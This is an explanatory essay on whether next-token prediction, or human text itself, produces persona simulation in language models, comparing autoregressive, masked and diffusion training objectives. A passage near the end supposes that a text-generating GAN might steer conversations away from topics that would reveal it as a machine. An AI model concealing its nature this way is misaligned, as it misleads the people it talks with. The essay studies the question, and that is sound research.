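# Masked and diffusion language models as a test of whether next-token prediction causes persona simulation

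## What is persona simulation, and why might the training objective matter?

A language model is a neural network that learns patterns from a large body of text and can then produce new text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Most models in use today learn by next-token prediction. The network receives the opening of a document and gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The network learns P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. To write, the model draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers call such a model autoregressive.

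Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on books, news articles, code and web forums. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues whatever document it is given. It can serve as a crude chatbot if given a transcript that shows a user talking to a helpful "Assistant" and stops where the Assistant's next line would begin. Developers then post-train the model on dialogues of this form, which makes helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The chatbots that the public uses have gone through both phases.

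Internet text comes from many people, and models trained on it are good at sounding like particular ones. A base model given the start of an irritated hotel review will probably continue it in an irritated tone. Here, a persona is a character, real or fictional, whose traits, beliefs and style a model's text expresses. Persona simulation means producing text by modelling the person or character who would have written it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as whatever stays constant across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, if their values stay the same and persona and situation together predict what they do.

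The models' ability to simulate personas could come from learning from human writing, from learning by predicting the next token, or only from the two combined.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, give the most developed statement of the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They claim that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional figures and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, a person chatting with an AI product is mostly dealing with the Assistant, much as a reader of *Hamlet* is dealing with Hamlet. The researchers don't claim the idea is original. They credit, among others, Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds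 (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*.

Their main illustration is a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. When she asks, David writes her a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance.

For this to make sense, the text has to keep Linda's beliefs apart from the facts of the story, because her request is only natural if she doesn't know what the reader knows. David also needs a motive and an action that suits it. A lukewarm reference hurts Linda without exposing him, while an open refusal might expose him. Marks and colleagues add that a model must also represent the story's implied author, since someone with certain tastes in office drama is telling it. But one completion can't prove that the network contains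 anything like a model of David. Rivalry for a promotion is a stock plot, and a system that cleverly recombined stock plots might produce the same story.

The forum version of the post, *the persona selection model*, puts the claim more formally. Pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas, including many candidate versions of the Assistant. Each post-training example, a request *x* with a reply *y*, then counts as evidence about which candidate is the right one. Written as Bayes' rule, for a candidate persona *p*:

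P(p | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, p) · P(p)

If a sarcastic Assistant is three times as likely as a sincere one to give a certain reply, training on that reply triples the odds that the Assistant is sarcastic. Training still leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, so which one appears also depends on the conversation so far and on chance. The post recommends predicting an AI product's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do. It also allows that post-training may teach new skills, that the Assistant may differ from one context to another, and that the model may drop out of character or play the part badly.

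Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian reading is somewhat too strong, and one of their experiments shows why. They wrote a message in the user's voice that offers the model a dice problem if a coin lands heads and a plan to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before saying how the coin landed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Over fifty variants of the message, its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. A model that only predicted what users write would not favour the nicer task, so post-training had evidently caused the Assistant's preferences to affect text in the user's voice. A study of what *pretraining* does therefore needs to use base models or give every model in a comparison the same post-training.

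Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary, expresses confidence that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but doubt about whether it is complete and whether it will hold under heavier post-training. Both doubts concern what happens after pretraining. The summary assumes that pretraining, which it describes as learning to predict what comes next, teaches the simulation of characters. Minder and colleagues are more guarded and call that claim a hypothesis.

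A commenter on the forum version complained more generally that most of the evidence would have looked just as favourable to the theory had it come out the other way, and that successful advance predictions would be much stronger evidence. The exchange that followed was mostly about models trained on insecure code. The reply was that the theory made the observed result more likely than the opposite one, which seems fair for some examples and less obvious for others. Still, the request for advance predictions is a good one, and models trained on human text with an objective other than next-token prediction are an obvious place to make them.

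### Three behaviours to look for

"Simulating a persona" is too vague to measure directly, so it helps to split it into three behaviours, each with a sign an outsider can observe.

Author inference means using a text's cues to work out traits of its writer, and using those traits in prediction. The most striking sign of it is that a model can name the writer. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading models identify many human authors from a single text, without web access, tools or a list of candidates. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, a journalist reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from unpublished drafts, including some from her school days and some in genres she had never published in. Her account is an anecdote, and naming the writer is an imperfect measure of author inference. A name can come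 from a text's subject matter as well as its voice, and a correct guess doesn't show that the model *uses* the writer's identity when it continues the text.

A toy experiment by Andreas covers both halves of the definition. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. The first believed a set of statements A, the second believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels, and trained a small next-token model on them. A linear classifier could recover the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the internal state to its average over A-type articles, the model produced A-type statements 89% of the time. So the network had inferred the author's type and used it to generate what came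 next. Real authors don't fall into three clean types, and the result only proves that this *can* happen.

Role-play means answering consistently as a person or character described in the context. Andreas gives an example in which a GPT-3 model changes a character's belief to fit the character's description. The character, Pat, watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. If Pat is a physicist in the prompt, the model has Pat predict that they will fall at the same rate, but if Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model has Pat expect the ball to land first.

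If a model is playing a role, a reader should be able to tell from the output alone which character it was assigned. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports a test of this on 145,090 posts and comments from simulated users. A classifier had to pick the right persona out of the 43 that had written at least 25 texts. It succeeded 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% for random guessing, and 50.8% of the time on the output of Google's Gemma model alone. This shows that the assigned persona is recognizable, but it is weaker evidence that the persona's beliefs or temperament are consistent, because a character described as a nurse will mention hospitals, and a classifier can identify the persona from such words alone.

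Persona steering means changing the persona that a model expresses, by altering its context, its internal activations (the numbers that pass between the network's layers while it runs) or its weights. The sign is a shift in some trait, measured over many replies. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) has a convenient formula for the quantity that should shift:

E_p(θ; c, x) = the average of s_p(x, y) over replies y from the model

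Here θ stands for the weights, c for the instruction that requests a persona, x for the situation, and s_p for a score of how strongly a reply shows the trait. Changing c is ordinary prompting, which overlaps with role-play, but role-play tests measure whether the character is coherent, while steering tests measure how far the trait moves. Changing θ means more training. Activation steering changes neither and instead adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Marks and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy and could use them to induce the matching behaviour.

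A model might show one of these behaviours without the others. For example, it might be excellent at guessing who wrote a passage but very bad at keeping up a character for two pages. If the training objective matters, it may matter more for some behaviours than for others.

### Objective and data arrive together

Nearly every result so far comes from the kind of model that Shanahan and colleagues describe, a network trained on a large body of human-generated text to predict the next token. Because these models combine human text with the next-token objective, the results can't show which of the two causes persona simulation. Similarly, if every patient who took a new drug also changed their diet, and all of them recovered, a doctor couldn't tell which had worked, even after seeing many more such patients.

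Minder and colleagues kept next-token training fixed and varied the text. They inserted short first-person reflections, written to express a chosen set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and gave all the variants the same post-training. Models trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining followed the chosen values more faithfully than models trained on them only at the end, and they picked the risky option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. Marks and colleagues mention a similar finding by Tice and colleagues (2026) that more descriptions of badly behaved AI in the pretraining text produce a worse-behaved assistant, and more descriptions of well-behaved AI produce a better-behaved one.

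The experiment is good evidence that the training text shapes which persona an assistant ends up with. But all of Minder's variants learned by next-token prediction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reflections would have had the same effect under another training objective.

The same gap appears in an argument in the comments on the persona selection post. One reader bet that a language model trained on the writings of an alien civilisation would have more in common with our language models than our models have with us. Another replied that the training data determines most of what a model does, so a model trained on English can predict human moral judgements but one trained on Klingon can't. They didn't reach agreement, and existing models probably couldn't have settled the question, because they mostly share one training process and learn from human text.

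BART and T5, which were pretrained to repair damaged text, are partial exceptions to the pattern. Andreas also discusses a study of these models by Li and colleagues (2021), which found that their internal states encoded facts about objects in a story, such as whether a beaker was empty, with up to 97% accuracy. Editing those states changed what the models wrote next. This gives some support to the view that next-token prediction isn't essential. But the facts concerned beakers and rooms, not the character of a writer, and both models still produce their output from left to right, one token at a time.

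Two other families of model depart more clearly from next-token prediction. A masked language model, such as Google's BERT, learns to restore hidden tokens from the visible tokens on both sides, so it can learn from the same human text without predicting a continuation. A diffusion language model learns to restore text at every level of corruption, and it writes by refining a corrupted or fully masked sequence over several steps. It can therefore also hold a conversation or play a part, so researchers can test it on all three behaviours.

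If masked and diffusion models infer authors, play characters and respond to steering about as well as autoregressive models of the same size trained on the same data, then next-token prediction in particular is not what produces personas. Some form of text prediction might still be necessary, because masked and diffusion models also learn by predicting missing human text from the text around it. If they do clearly worse, the training objective becomes a strong candidate for the cause, but only once researchers have ruled out simpler explanations, such as a smaller model or poorer text.

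## How do masked and diffusion training differ from next-token prediction?

Next-token, masked and diffusion training all hide part of a human text and have the network predict the hidden part. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the network's probabilities were from the right answers. The three methods differ in which tokens they hide and how much each prediction counts toward the loss.

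### Three loss functions

Take a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, and let P be the probability that the network gives. The loss for next-token prediction is

autoregressive loss = −Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), summed over every position i from 1 to n

Each term, −log P, scores the prediction of one token. It is 0 if the network gave the true token a probability of 1, and it rises steeply as that probability nears 0. Suppose the text is "Linda trusts David", with each word as one token. The network gives "Linda" a probability of 0.01 as the opening word, "trusts" 0.1 after "Linda", and "David" 0.2 after "Linda trusts". With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 + 2.3 + 1.6 = 8.5. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the three, 0.0002, and −log 0.0002 is also 8.5. Lowering the autoregressive loss therefore makes the training text as a whole more probable under the network.

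Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, wanted each prediction to use the words on both sides of a gap. Ordinary next-token training can't do this, because a network that also receives the words to the right already has the answer and can copy it. So they picked 15% of the tokens in each text at random. A blank, called a mask token, replaced 80% of the picked tokens, a random token replaced another 10%, and the last 10% stayed as they were. They made these exceptions because mask tokens don't occur in the ordinary text that people later give the model. The loss is

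masked loss = −Σ log P(wᵢ | w̃), summed over the picked positions i

where w̃ is the damaged text. The other 85% of the tokens serve only as context. BERT also trained on a second task, which was to tell whether one passage really followed another in the source.

Masked diffusion uses blanks too, but the share of blanks changes from one training text to the next. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the version behind their model LLaDA. For each text, training draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and then blanks each token with probability t. At t = 0.1 the network receives a nearly complete text, and at t = 0.95 it receives a few scattered words. The loss is

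diffusion loss = the average, over t and over the choice of blanks, of (1/t) · Σ −log P(wᵢ | w̃), summed over the blank positions i

At masking rate t, a text of n tokens has about t·n blanks, so the sum has more terms when t is high. Dividing by t scales the sum to a full n tokens at every masking rate.

A diffusion model's probability for a text is the chance that its writing procedure would produce exactly that text. The procedure can reach a long text by too many routes for researchers to add up their probabilities. But the diffusion loss is, on average, at least −log of the text's probability, so lowering the loss on the training text raises the minimum probability the model can give it. Nie and colleagues regard this guarantee as an important difference from BERT, whose training with a fixed share of blanks doesn't provide one.

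### How each model writes

A next-token model generates one token per run of the network, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs. Each token can depend on all the earlier ones.

BERT has no comparable procedure for generating text. It can fill a few gaps in an otherwise complete text, but its training never included a text with most of the words missing. Devlin and colleagues designed BERT for tasks such as answering questions and judging whether one sentence implies another, and they added a small output layer for each task.

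A masked diffusion model starts from a row of blanks whose length the user sets in advance. If the reply is shorter than the row, the model fills the remaining places with end-of-text tokens. The procedure lowers the masking rate from 1 to 0 in steps. In each step from a rate t to a lower rate s, the network predicts all the blanks at once. The sampler (the program that picks the tokens) then keeps, on average, a share 1 − s/t of the predictions and blanks the rest again. With eight blanks and four equal steps, the first step lowers the rate from 1 to 0.75 and fills about two blanks. The second lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5 and fills about a third of the remaining six, which is again two. The steps continue until no blanks are left.

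The basic sampler chooses at random which predictions to keep. Nie and colleagues also tried keeping the ones the network was most confident in, and generating long texts in blocks from left to right. A user's request stays intact, and only the reply starts as blanks. Nie and colleagues post-trained LLaDA the same way, hiding tokens only in the replies.

The sampler draws all the tokens it fills in one step from the same run of the network, so none of them can depend on the others. Suppose a reply starts with two blanks, and similar replies in the training text start with "Good evening" half the time and "Hey mate" the other half. The network correctly gives "Good" and "Hey" 50% each for the first blank, and "evening" and "mate" 50% each for the second. If the sampler fills both blanks at once, it draws each word independently, so half of the replies will start with "Good mate" or "Hey evening".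 If it fills the first blank and then runs the network again, the second prediction depends on the first word, which prevents these mismatches.

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) mentions that this independence occasionally causes local inconsistencies and conflicting grammar. With a single step, every token is independent of every other, as Dieleman (2026) points out in *Continuous diffusion language models*. So a diffusion model may reply incoherently just because the sampler used too few steps, even if the network has learned the right probabilities.

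### Other kinds of noise

A model trained with masking can't revise a token once it has filled it in, a drawback that *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes. Random-token noise avoids this. Training replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of blanks, so the model must also work out which tokens are wrong. When it generates text, it can then replace tokens it chose earlier. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released with open weights in 2026, uses this kind of noise, and some researchers combine it with masking.

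Continuous diffusion represents each token as a list of numbers and gradually adds noise to those numbers, much as image generators do with pictures. Dieleman, who worked on several early versions, says researchers almost entirely stopped using it for language after 2023. In one measurement that year, its training was 64 times less efficient than next-token training. Researchers returned to it in 2026, and some new papers claim that it rivals masking and random-token noise, but there is no agreement yet on how best to do it.

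### Masked diffusion as prediction in every order

The arithmetic of the autoregressive loss doesn't require going from left to right. A model could first predict that the third word is "David", then predict "Linda" from "David", and then "trusts" from both. The three probabilities would again multiply to give a probability for the sentence. An any-order autoregressive model trains in this way on randomly chosen orders:

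any-order loss = the average, over all possible orders of the n positions, of the autoregressive loss in that order

The words keep their places in the sentence, and only the order in which the network predicts them changes.

Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024) prove in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* that the any-order loss and the masked diffusion loss are the same. They credit Hoogeboom and colleagues (2022) with an earlier proof connecting the two kinds of model. Their own analysis doesn't apply directly to random-token noise.

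Three words are enough to see why the two losses agree. "Linda trusts David" has six possible orders of prediction:

1. Linda, trusts, David
2. Linda, David, trusts
3. trusts, Linda, David
4. trusts, David, Linda
5. David, Linda, trusts
6. David, trusts, Linda

Order 1 is ordinary next-token prediction. The network predicts "David" with no other word visible in orders 5 and 6, from "Linda" alone in order 2, from "trusts" alone in order 4, and from both words in orders 1 and 3. Each order counts equally, so these four predictions have weights of 2/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6.

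Masked diffusion produces the same weights without mentioning orders at all. At masking rate t, each word is blank with probability t and visible with probability 1 − t. The chance that "David" is the only blank is therefore t(1 − t)². The loss multiplies this by 1/t, which leaves (1 − t)², and the average of (1 − t)² over all values of t between 0 and 1 is 1/3. The other cases work out in the same way:

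| Text the network receives | Orders that predict "David" from it | Chance of this text at rate t, times 1/t | Average over t |
|---|---|---|---|
| (blank) (blank) (blank) | 2 of 6 | t² | 1/3 |
| Linda (blank) (blank) | 1 of 6 | t(1 − t) | 1/6 |
| (blank) trusts (blank) | 1 of 6 | t(1 − t) | 1/6 |
| Linda trusts (blank) | 2 of 6 | (1 − t)² | 1/3 |

By symmetry, the same holds for "Linda" and "trusts". For a text of n tokens with k blanks, Ou and colleagues derive the weight (k − 1)!(n − k)!/n!, where 4!, for example, means 4 · 3 · 2 · 1. The match requires the factor 1/t, because without it each prediction from the fully blank sentence would count three times as much as a prediction from a partly blank one.

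The sentence allows twelve predictions, because each of the three words can be predicted from four different sets of visible words. Left-to-right order uses three of the twelve, and by the weights above these make up 28% of the diffusion loss's weight. The share falls quickly as texts get longer. In a ten-token sentence, left-to-right order uses ten of the 5,120 possible predictions, and those ten have about 2% of the weight. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) describes the same contrast between next-token training, which solves one infilling problem per position, and masked diffusion training, which solves exponentially many.

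Masked diffusion training still includes next-token prediction, as one of very many orders in which the model learns to predict tokens. If diffusion models turned out to be bad at simulating personas, learning to predict one token at a time from others couldn't be enough to produce that ability, because diffusion models learn to do that too. Possible explanations would include the fixed left-to-right order of next-token prediction and the other differences between the models.

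### What the equivalence leaves open

Ou and colleagues checked their result by training small models with four versions of the loss that are equivalent in theory. They compared the models' perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when predicting tokens. A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it had 50 equally likely tokens to choose from. On one set of test passages, the four models scored between 49.6 and 51.7. Ou and colleagues attributed the small differences to the way training estimates each loss from limited data.

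A diffusion model differs from a left-to-right one even though the loss can be written as two equivalent formulas. A perfect model would reach the same lowest loss in any order, because the total uncertainty in a text doesn't depend on the order in which its tokens are uncovered. But real networks learn some orders more easily than others. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares a left-to-right model with an any-order model, both trained on the same web text, with the same architecture and the size of the smallest GPT-2. The any-order model learned significantly more slowly at first.

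The any-order model may learn more slowly partly because it has to handle so many orders, but that can't be the whole explanation. Xue and colleagues also trained a model on a single fixed scrambled order, and it too learned much more slowly than the left-to-right model, so left-to-right order itself seems to suit language. When they scrambled tokens only within short blocks and kept the blocks in left-to-right order, the model learned at a speed between the two. Spending 10% of training on left-to-right order improved the any-order model's predictions in that order and, more surprisingly, in random orders. Their largest models had about 350 million parameters, so it's unclear whether much larger models would show the same gaps.

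A single network can also give the same sentence different probabilities in different orders. It might give "Linda trusts David" a probability of 0.0002 in order 1 and 0.0003 in order 6, although the laws of probability require the two to be equal. Ou and colleagues expect such inconsistencies in general, but suggest that averaging over many orders might make a model more robust.

Training doesn't have to weight all prediction orders equally. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) proves that giving each position its own masking schedule makes some orders more likely than others, and *Set Diffusion* (2026) relates the two losses for any choice of orders. Left-to-right training is then one end of a range, and researchers could train models at several points along it. *Set Diffusion* also warns that if training strongly favours a few orders, the masked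 diffusion loss becomes inefficient, because only a few tokens in each batch contribute much to learning.

### Four differences that usually come together

A typical next-token model differs from BERT and from a typical masked diffusion model in four ways at once:

| | Next-token model | BERT | Masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of prediction | Left to right | Scattered tokens, with most of the text visible | Every order equally |
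| Attention | Causal | Bidirectional | Usually bidirectional |
| Share of text hidden | From the whole text to the last token, always at the end | 15%, scattered | Any share, scattered |
| Order of generation | Left to right | No standard procedure | Random or by confidence, often several tokens at once |

Xue and colleagues changed only the order of prediction. Attention lets each position in the network use information from other positions. Causal attention limits this to tokens earlier in the input, while bidirectional attention includes all of them. Xue and colleagues kept causal attention but fed the tokens in shuffled order, labeling each with its true place in the sentence and the place to predict next. The resulting model has the loss of a masked diffusion model and a network built like GPT.

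Under the same any-order loss, Xue and colleagues found that models with causal attention had worse perplexity than models with bidirectional attention. With causal attention, "Linda, David" and "David, Linda" can lead to different predictions for "trusts", even though the position labels put each name in the same place both times. The network therefore has to learn fifteen predictions for a three-token sentence instead of twelve, and vastly more for a long text. The perplexity gap closed when the researchers averaged the predictions over several orderings of the visible words.

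Even careful comparisons often change prediction order and attention together. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares models of 7 million to 2 billion parameters that share a basic architecture and training settings. The only difference is that one kind predicts the next token with causal attention, while the other predicts masked tokens with full attention. This comparison is much better controlled than most, but either change could still explain a difference between the two kinds.

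BERT's training hides a much smaller share of the text than next-token or masked diffusion training does. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* notes that predicting a token from everything before it is the same as masking that token and everything after it. Averaged over all positions, next-token training therefore hides about half of the text, and so does masked diffusion. BERT nearly always has plenty of context on both sides of a hidden token, which may let it rely on nearby words more than the other models can. It also learns from only 15% of the tokens in each pass, compared with about half for a diffusion model and almost all for a next-token model.

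Devlin and colleagues made their smaller BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT to compare the two. BERT averaged 79.6 on a set of language-understanding tests, against 75.1 for GPT. The networks were nearly identical apart from attention, but BERT also predicted different tokens, with a different share of the text hidden, and had the extra task of matching passages. We can't tell from the scores alone which of these differences helped.

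Generation order is the easiest of the four to change because it requires no new training. A masked diffusion model can write one token at a time in any order, including left to right, and DiffusionGemma can still write that way after its diffusion training. If a diffusion model plays a character badly when it fills many tokens at once but well when it writes one token at a time, the sampler is causing the problem.

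Apart from BERT's passage-matching task, all three losses are weighted sums of cross-entropy terms, −log P(true token | visible text). They differ in the weights and in which parts of the text are visible. None contains a term for the writer's identity, beliefs or mood, so whichever tokens training hides, the network can lower its loss only by giving more probability to the words that a person actually wrote.

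## Why would one objective produce personas and another not?

If a network learns anything about writers during training, that knowledge must have helped it predict their words. Researchers disagree about how much this depends on predicting the *next* word. Some think order matters because next-token prediction moves a scene forward one step at a time. Others think any accurate prediction of text requires some model of its author. The objective may also hardly matter, because human writing contains so much information about its writers that any good model of the writing will also represent them.

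### Next-token prediction as a law of motion

The fullest argument that sequential prediction produces personas is janus's *Simulators* (2022), an essay on the Alignment Forum. It compares a GPT model to the laws of physics, which describe how any situation develops, whether it contains a person or a rock, and have no goals of their own. A next-token model is likewise a rule for extending any text, and each token it adds moves the scene in the text forward a little. The characters in the scene, which janus calls simulacra, may have goals and may work against each other, but the rule that produces them stays the same. The prompt sets the starting conditions, so a different prompt produces different characters.

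The essay defines the objective more broadly than this picture suggests. A simulator is any model trained with a predictive loss on raw data, "invariant to architecture or data type", and its objective is "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". This means the model receives part of a sample, not necessarily the beginning, and should give the rest the probabilities that the training data justifies. A stricter version covers only models that training pushes "to minimize single-step predictive error". According to janus, the best possible solution to this version is the "time evolution" rule that created the training samples, and here order does seem to matter.

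In an appendix, janus considers whether masked language models are simulators. Of the six properties of GPT listed there, BERT has five, including an incentive to model its training data faithfully. It lacks only the ability to generate rollouts, which are continuations that carry a scene forward through time. Diffusion models lack it too, and janus puts a question mark for whether they converge to the simulation objective. The essay gives no reasons for these entries, and in 2022 diffusion models were best known for generating images. So janus claims only that a masked model doesn't naturally generate scenes in which characters act, not that it can't represent characters.

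The entry for diffusion is debatable. A masked diffusion model also applies one rule repeatedly to its own output, but its steps don't follow the order of the story. In the story about Linda and David, it might write the lukewarm reference first and later fill in why David wrote it. This could make the characters worse, but it isn't obvious that it would. Human writers often know the ending before they start, and they go back and revise, so left-to-right order doesn't exactly match how the training text was written either.

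The essay also notes elsewhere that GPT generates no rollouts during training, which weakens the case for sequential prediction. Training scores each prediction against the next token of a human text and does not evaluate the model's own continuations. The model generates an unfolding scene only when someone uses it after training. If next-token training is especially good at producing personas, the reason must lie in the individual predictions it rewards.

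### Predicting a writer and imitating one

In a review of *Simulators*, Oliver Habryka says the essay's core thesis is wrong and refers readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The page's writer presumably chose the primes first and multiplied them. A next-token model receives the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the rest of the line, and factoring is far harder than multiplying. A model that copied the writer's procedure could produce convincing lines of its own and still fail to predict the ones on the page.

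The objective affects which problem the network has to solve. On the line "2021, 43, 47", for example, a next-token model has to factor 2021 to predict the rest. If a masked model receives the line with only the first number blank, it has to multiply 43 by 47, as the writer did. If only the 43 is blank, it has to divide. Masked diffusion trains on all of these versions, so on this line it sometimes comes closer than left-to-right prediction to what the writer did.

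A model could predict what people write very well without reasoning as they do, because the loss rewards correct probabilities however the network arrives at them. Information about the writer can improve those probabilities, but so can knowledge of arithmetic and geography.

Rohin Shah defended a modest version of the essay in the same comments. He suggested predicting what a base model will write by working out which real-world process most probably produced the text so far, then asking what that process would produce next. Habryka agreed that this gives reasonable predictions, but said this was only because it more or less restates the model's training task. If he is right, a similar rule should work for BERT, asking what the process would have written in the gap instead of what it would write next. The rule's success would then be evidence for prediction in general, not for predicting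 in any particular order.

### Accurate prediction and the author

Andreas gives the argument for prediction in general its clearest form, although he writes about next-token models. He begins with how text comes about. A writer has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be. From these the writer forms an intention I to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

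(B, D) → I → U

The training data contains only text, not the writers' beliefs or desires. But because a writer's beliefs and desires shape the whole text, a network that infers them from one part can predict the other parts better. In the toy encyclopedia, where each author believed a different set of statements, Andreas says that a reliable model "must infer the likely author of a prefix" to choose statements that fit. He claims that real models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of what a text's author believes, wants and intends, and that these representations then affect what the models write.

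Marks and colleagues list modelling the author as one of many skills that accurate prediction requires. Continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires multiplication, continuing many chess games requires the rules of chess, and continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Barack Obama.

The evidence Andreas collects supports a weaker claim than "must". Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a small next-token model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The activation of a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was good or bad. Fixing the neuron at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the model wrote praise or complaints. The model had learned to represent a reviewer's attitude to a product, which is a very small part of a persona.

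Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tested models on questions whose most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no facts about the test questions, so the difference must have come from the description of the answerer and the sample answers.

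Andreas also includes failures, such as a GPT-3 sample whose narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and also that she always made it for them when they were a child. No one with consistent beliefs would write this. A model can therefore predict text well enough to write fluent paragraphs while representing the speaker only roughly. Larger models make fewer such mistakes, as we would expect if better prediction requires a better model of the author, but they also improve at nearly everything else.

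Both works describe prediction as continuing a text from its opening, but their reasoning assumes only that the visible words contain evidence about the writer and that the writer's traits affect the hidden words. Neither assumption depends on which words come first.

### Two authors and a gap

Suppose two authors wrote equal shares of a collection of texts. The first uses British spelling 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Each author chooses every spelling independently of the others. The chance of a British spelling in a gap is 0.5 when no other spelling is visible.

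Now let one British spelling appear before the gap. By Bayes' rule,

P(first author) = (0.5 · 0.9) / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1) = 0.90

P(British spelling in the gap) = 0.90 · 0.9 + 0.10 · 0.1 = 0.82

A masked model can also use the text after the gap. With one British spelling on each side,

P(first author) = 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.988

P(British spelling in the gap) ≈ 0.988 · 0.9 + 0.012 · 0.1 ≈ 0.89

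A network that ignores the author and always assigns a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on each spelling. A network that infers the author has an average loss of 0.47 when one other spelling is visible and 0.41 when two are. These averages include cases where the spellings disagree.

Both objectives reward inferring the author, and it doesn't matter whether the evidence comes before or after the gap. Two British spellings before the gap would also give 0.89. In a text with three such spellings, a next-token model predicts the first with no others visible, the second with one visible and the third with two. Its total loss is 0.69 + 0.47 + 0.41 = 1.57, compared with 2.08 for a network that ignores the author. The masked diffusion loss is also 1.57, because it gives equal weight to predictions with none, one and two of the other spellings visible. BERT usually has both other spellings available,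 so inferring the author lowers its loss by about 0.28 per prediction, compared with an average of 0.17 for the other two objectives. If habits like spelling were the only clues in a text, BERT's objective would reward author inference the most.

The example is weak because the network could make all of these predictions without representing an author, just by learning that British spellings tend to occur together. With only one habit to predict, that correlation leads to the same predictions as a model of the author.

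A model of the author becomes more useful when writers differ in many ways. If twenty habits vary from author to author, a network could learn the correlations between all 190 pairs of habits separately, or it could learn one variable for the type of author and twenty links from that variable to the habits. The second solution uses much less capacity, which is some reason to expect a network with limited capacity to learn it, though training may not find the most compact solution. The variable also might not represent a person, because a newspaper's house style would create the same correlations.

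### Human text as the cause

The example depends on the data at least as much as on the objective. If both writers had spelled alike, no training method could have taught a model to tell them apart. Andreas points to the data when he says that training on text alone yields ready-made models of how people's mental states lead to words. *Simulators* goes further and calls it conceivable that records of human behaviour, such as text, are enough to reconstruct a virtual intelligence that functions at a human level. The forum reader who gave the example of a model trained on Klingon made the same kind of argument. On this view, the objective affects how quickly a model learns about writers, but the model will eventually learn about them under any objective that leads it to model human writing well.

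A model that matched human text perfectly would be able to role-play any writer, but researchers wouldn't necessarily be able to steer its personas from the inside. janus points out that with unlimited data, counting what follows every possible beginning would eventually reveal the true rule behind the text. A giant table of those counts could continue a letter in any writer's voice, and a reader would see perfect persona simulation. Yet the table would have no separate entry for the writer's beliefs or temperament that anyone could find or edit. Real networks are far too small to store such a table and have to compress the data, so the case for an internal author model rests on compression as well as on the text.

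Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are a harder case for this view. In a GAN, one network produces samples and a second classifies samples as real or generated. The first never sees the real data and learns only from how the second classifies its samples. In principle, it should still end up producing samples indistinguishable from the training data, but janus describes a GAN for anime pictures that always posed its characters with their hands out of view, because hands are hard to draw. The essay suggests that a text GAN might steer conversations away from topics that would reveal it as a machine. If so, changing the objective could change a model's personas even when the human text it is trained on stays the same.

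A GAN can avoid drawing hands because its generator is scored only on the images it produces. Next-token, masked and diffusion training all score the network on text that people wrote, so when a sentence about hands comes up in training, the network has to predict it. These three methods are much more like each other than like a GAN, which makes it more plausible that they would all lead to similar personas.

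### When nearby words settle the gap

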